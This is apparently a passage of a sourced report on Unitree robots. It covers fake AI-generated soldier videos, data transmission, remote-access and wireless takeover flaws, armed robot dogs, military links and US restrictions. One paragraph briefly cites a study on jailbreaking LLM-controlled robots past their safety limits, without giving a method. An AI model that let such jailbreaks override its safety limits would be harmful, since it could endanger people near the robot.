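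The American researchers Martina interviewed wanted help turning such work into products, and none wanted to keep it secret. Gavin Kenneally, a member of the Pennsylvania team, founded Ghost Robotics, which has shipped about 1,000 of its Vision 60 robot dogs at more than $165,000 each. Unitree sold 18,000 robot dogs in 2025 alone, and its Go2 starts at $1,600. The Vision 60 is a rugged machine for military customers, so it is fairer to compare its price with that of Unitree's larger B series, which the company lists in the United States for less than $100,000.

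Robot makers in the United States and China cannot easily do without suppliers from the other country. Kenneally still struggles to avoid Chinese magnets. Kharon, an American firm that investigates business ties, reported that imported materials made up about 20 percent of Unitree's purchases, and linked some of the company's suppliers to Nvidia computers and Intel-brand cameras.

### The false "robot soldier" videos

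*Are China's robot soldiers just AI fakes?* (Steinwehr, 2026), a fact check for the German broadcaster DW, found that two videos of humanoid robot soldiers that appeared within a week of the gala were AI-generated. The first, which lasts 48 seconds, shows a dozen humanoids with machine guns running across a shooting range below snowy mountains. In the second, armed humanoids fight among ruined houses alongside four-legged robots.

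The robots in the first video resemble G1s, but the lettering on their chests keeps vanishing and only partly matches Unitree's name. One robot passes through a stack of sandbags, and a loaded magazine disappears from a gun two seconds later. An officer's hand merges with his radio. Philipp Cachee, a ballistics expert, noticed that in at least two places the guns ejected no shells. In the second video, a robot pulls its leg through a solid fence.

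Both videos carried AI labels on the Chinese platform Bilibili, where the second video's uploader had marked it as AI-generated entertainment. The labels were lost as the clips spread, and posts on X presented both as real. Somebody also added a faulty copy of a state television logo to the second clip. Three of the posts Steinwehr examined had more than 2.5 million views combined. One poster linked the second clip directly to the gala, calling it training for "kung fu robots".

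The fakes don't rule out real tests of armed humanoids, as Steinwehr points out, but they show how easily the gala could make a false claim believable. Viewers had just watched real G1s run in formation with weapons, so a clip of G1s with rifles was not much harder to believe.

### What data the robots send

The G1 can record the rooms it walks through with its depth camera, LiDAR and microphones. In September 2025, security researchers reported that the robot was collecting data from several kinds of sensors and transmitting it without notifying the operator. Owners might willingly share recordings to help improve the robot, but they can't make that choice if they don't know about the transmission.

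The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) cited a Unitree privacy policy under which the company stores user data in China, and added that Chinese law obliges companies to comply with state security demands. The policy covers the Go2 robot dog, so it is only indirect evidence about the G1. It also does not show that the Chinese authorities have ever asked for such data.

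The harm the data could do depends on where the robot works. At a trade fair, it records little that a visitor couldn't film with a phone, but in a prison it could record the layout and the guards' routines. The committee wrote that one American vendor planned to place 100 Unitree robots in a state prison system and eventually aimed for 1,000.

An owner can reduce the risk by keeping the robot off the internet. FDD's *As Chinese Robotics Industry Surges, Senate Considers Limited Federal Procurement Ban* (2026) describes a US Senate bill from March 2026 that relies on a similar idea. The bill would bar federal spending on certain Chinese robots, except for counterterrorism and counterintelligence work if the buyer has modified the robot so that it can't send data to its maker.

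### Hacking

How much data collection concerns an owner depends on how far they trust Unitree. A security flaw can also give strangers access, including people Unitree would want to keep out.

In March 2025, the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that the Go1 robot dog came with an undocumented remote-access service. It was on by default and connected the robot to a server in China. Someone with access to the service could watch the robot's video or log in to its computer. The researchers counted 1,900 connected robots.

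The researchers accepted that such services have legitimate uses, including for repairs, but called this one a backdoor because it ran without the owner's knowledge or consent. Unitree denied that it was an intentional backdoor and said it was a vulnerability that the company had fixed. The two sides were partly using the word differently, since the researchers applied it to what the service allowed, while Unitree's denial was about the company's intentions, which examining the robot can't settle.

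The flaw that researchers published in September 2025 is more relevant to humanoids because it affected the G1 and H1 as well as the Go2 and B2 robot dogs. An attacker within wireless range could take full control of a robot, which could then infect others nearby. This is a particular concern for rental companies, stage crews and others who keep many robots together. A hijacked G1 could also injure someone with a kick.

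As of 29 September 2025, Unitree had declined to comment on the wireless flaw. No independent retest of a repaired G1 appears to have been published in 2026, so outsiders can't easily tell how well current models are protected. The H2 was not among the models named in the finding, but that doesn't show it was safe.

The House committee also cited a 2024 study, *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, as evidence that people can override the safety limits of Unitree's robots. The study concerns robots controlled by a large language model. There is no sign that the gala robots were controlled this way, so this weakness has little bearing on Wu BOT.

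Repairs depend on software updates, and owners who install them have to trust the company that wrote them. A ban on Chinese robots could have cut off these updates, but in July 2026 US regulators allowed them until at least 1 January 2029 for robots they had already approved, according to Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks*.

### Armed robot dogs

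The evidence of military use concerns Unitree's robot dogs, not its humanoids. In May 2024, Chinese state television showed two robot dogs in an exercise with Cambodian troops. They weighed about 15 and 50 kg, according to the defence publisher Janes. One had an automatic rifle on its back, and Unitree's name was clearly visible on its side, according to AOL's *Meet the Chinese army's latest weapon*, a reprint of a Guardian report. The Guardian identified the armed robot as a Go2, but Martina and Kharon identify it as the larger B1. The B1 is more likely, because Janes describes the 15 kg dog as a scout that sends back video, which suggests that the heavier dog carried the rifle.

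Two more cases followed in 2025. In April, the Chinese military released a video called "The Robot Dog's Time to Kill Has Come", which showed a robot dog with a rifle running beside soldiers. In July, a vocational college in Chongqing reported on a training exercise with two Unitree robot dogs, one carrying a rifle and the other a rocket launcher. According to Kharon, state media reported that students, teachers and a military training team had developed the demonstration together.

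US Marines have also armed a Unitree robot, fixing a rocket launcher to a Go1 during an exercise in California in September 2023, according to Martina, or in November, according to Kharon. In September 2023, the US Army obtained a waiver from the rules on buying American products so that it could buy two Unitree robot dogs. Martina could not establish whether the purchase went ahead.

Chinese footage is good evidence that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) has used Unitree's robots, but it doesn't show how the army got them. An army can buy a commercial robot through a dealer and attach a weapon to it, so neither this footage nor the Marines' similar exercise proves that Unitree was helping the military involved.

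### What links Unitree to the Chinese army

Unitree said in May 2024 that it did not sell to the PLA. According to War on the Rocks, the company added in August 2025 that it "has always been a civilian robotics company" and that third parties had made all the military modifications. In 2022, it had signed an open letter with Boston Dynamics and four other robot makers, promising not to weaponize their robots "or enable others to do so" and to review customers' intended uses when possible.

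Sales to universities are the best-documented problem for that promise. Kharon examined procurement records from 2018 to May 2025 and found at least eight university customers with licences for classified defence research or manufacturing. At least five customers were on American or Canadian export control lists. The clearest case is North University of China, which said in December 2022 that its Unitree purchase was for "weapon science and technology". Most of the other purchases are harder to interpret. Tongji University, which has bid for army contracts, bought $1.15 million worth of Unitree products, including ten humanoids, and said they were for research and teaching.

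*War on the Rocks* argued that Unitree "isn't really lying" when it calls itself civilian, because the Chinese system brings civilian technology to the army through universities and local development zones, without requiring a military contract or the company's consent. This could explain how both the denial and the footage can be true. The essay also cites the large share of Unitree's humanoid revenue that came from research and education, but this is weak evidence of military use because it includes sales to foreign laboratories and for ordinary teaching.

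Several other alleged links are weaker:

- The House committee wrote that Unitree had sold robots to Beihang University, which does missile research. The tender record it cites has a title about force-feedback gloves, so it is poor support unless the same order also included a robot.
- The committee noted that Unitree's B2 resembles the army's "Machine Wolf" and that this had led to speculation about shared technology. One of the articles it cites for a partnership with a manufacturer of the wolf has the word "speculation" in its own title.
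- Kharon found that a traffic data company had released a firefighting robot dog with Unitree in March 2026, a month after signing a cooperation agreement with a maker of the army's robot wolves. That connects Unitree to the wolves only through a third company, and Kharon does not report that any technology passed between them.

FDD, a Washington institute that wants tougher measures against Chinese robot makers, wrote that Unitree had acknowledged in its stock exchange filings that it received funding from PLA-connected programmes. Kharon, which also reviewed the filings, wrote that they contained no mention of military ties. Both could be right if Unitree named state research programmes without describing them as military and FDD made that connection itself.

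None of these sources documents a direct sale to the army or any help from Unitree in arming a robot. Unitree's silence is hard to interpret. In March 2025, China restricted what people may publish about the military, and Austin Wang, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Kharon that Unitree could not legally disclose details of the army's use of its robots even if it knew them.

### Which of these concerns the gala supports

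Researchers had published their main findings about data and hacking by September 2025, and Wu BOT added no new evidence on either. The armed robot dogs appeared before those findings.

The G1s showed physical abilities that would be useful to an army. They ran in formation, got up after a fall and kept hold of a staff while a person pushed against it. But they performed known moves on a stage that engineers had measured in advance. The act did not test whether they could find an opponent, tell that person from a civilian and decide whether to shoot, as a soldier must. Unitree's boxing robots of September 2026 come closer to this because, according to the company, they choose their own moves against an opponent. The analysts Kharon consulted expected even robot dogs, which are simpler and more stable, to have limited use on the battlefield for now.

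The gala gives more support to concerns about industrial competition, because four Chinese companies showed working humanoids in one evening. However, sales figures are better evidence of that competition than a broadcast.

### How Washington responded

The American campaign against Unitree began nine months before Wu BOT. In a letter of 6 May 2025, 24 members of the House of Representatives from both parties asked the government to investigate the company and consider it for three lists. The Pentagon keeps a list of Chinese military companies, and the Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports to the companies on it. The third is the Covered List of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which names electronic equipment that the FCC won't approve for the American market.

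The letter is a political document, and its claims need checking. This applies to its claim about the gloves and to its figure of $140 billion for Hangzhou's science and technology fund, which is ten times Kharon's figure.

In February 2026, the month of the gala, the Pentagon published a new list that included Unitree, then immediately withdrew it without explanation. In March, senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, introduced their bill on federal purchases. The Pentagon listed Unitree again on 8 June, along with companies such as Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). The Pentagon called Unitree a "contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base". This charge is broader than selling weapons, because the law also covers companies that contribute through "military-civil fusion",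 China's policy of joining civilian and military development.

The table shows how this listing differs from the FCC's later decision.

| Measure | What it forbids | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon list, from 30 June 2026 | new, renewed or extended Pentagon contracts with Unitree | sales to companies, universities and private buyers |
| Pentagon list, from 30 June 2027 | Pentagon contracts for goods that Unitree made, whoever sells them | products from other makers that contain Unitree components |
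| FCC Covered List, from 28 July 2026 | approval of new foreign-made humanoids and robot dogs | approved models, robots already bought and federal use |

The Pentagon cannot sign certain contracts with companies that share a lobbyist with a listed firm, and the president has to report to Congress on whether any listed companies belong on a separate list of companies whose shares Americans are banned from trading. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, wanted businesses to go further than the law requires. He said in the committee's *American Companies & Governments Should Cut Ties* (2026) that the listed companies were "working with the Chinese military against our national interests".

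WNYC's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD* reported that Alibaba and Baidu publicly rejected their listings. The Chinese embassy accused the United States of overstretching the idea of national security. Unitree maintains that its robots are for civilian use, and it did not answer Martina's questions in August.

Several of the newly listed companies were considering lawsuits, according to WilmerHale, though no suit by Unitree seems to have become public. Courts usually defer to the Pentagon in such cases. But Law360's *Drone-Maker Gets Partial Do-Over In Chinese Gov't Ties Suit* reports that a federal appeals court partly overturned a Pentagon victory over a drone maker because the Pentagon had given no public reason for part of its decision. A company with a similar complaint could use that ruling, but it might win only a better explanation rather than removal from the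 list.

### The push for a wider ban

On 22 July 2026, the US House of Representatives passed its annual defence bill by 219 votes to 206. The bill would ban the military from using Chinese robots, Chen (2026) reported in *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies*. It also includes part of Moolenaar's GUARD Act and would require the Pentagon to start deciding whether the whole country should ban the robots, according to the House Select Committee on China (2026). The bill cannot become law without the Senate, whose own version was stalled at the time, according to MeriTalk.

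The full GUARD Act is stricter, requiring security agencies to review humanoids and robot dogs from countries that the United States considers adversaries. Any product they had not reviewed within a year would go on the Covered List automatically. Robbins (2026), testifying for an association of drone and robot makers, argued that Congress should act before Chinese robots become common. He said that by the time restrictions on drones arrived, a single Chinese manufacturer accounted for 96 percent of the drones detected in American airspace. The association's members would gain from less competition, but a ban is less disruptive when few people own the product.

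The FCC acted six days after the House vote. The FCC (2026) quoted security agencies that feared foreign robots could be used to spy on Americans or that someone could "remotely commandeer" them. The agencies also objected to relying on foreign supply. The rule depends on where a robot is made, so it also covers humanoids that American companies build abroad. The Pentagon can grant exceptions. Reuters expected many non-Chinese suppliers to get them (Ma, 2026, *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*). China's commerce ministry called the rule discriminatory and threatened countermeasures.

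The G1 and the H2 already had FCC approval, so Unitree could keep selling them in the United States. The faster "Superman" and the H2-X guard robot came out after the decision and would presumably need an exception. Unitree warned investors that the FCC could also withdraw existing approvals.

The United States accounted for 13.3 percent of Unitree's revenue in 2025, down from 19.5 percent a year earlier. American sales still rose from about 76 million to about 223 million yuan, calculated by applying these shares to the company's main revenue in each year. Losing those sales would hurt Unitree but not threaten its survival. Kangyuxiao Li, an analyst at Morningstar, expected the US ban on foreign-made humanoid robots to protect American developers from price competition without materially slowing Chinese humanoids, according to ABC News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China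 over national security* (2026).

The ban may affect American laboratories sooner than it affects Unitree. The Wire China reported in November 2025 that Unitree's cheap robots were spreading in academic research and public safety, and Nvidia's humanoid for researchers uses a Unitree body. Laboratories can keep buying the approved models, but they will fall behind laboratories abroad if Unitree's next robots are much better and no American company offers a similar one at a similar price.
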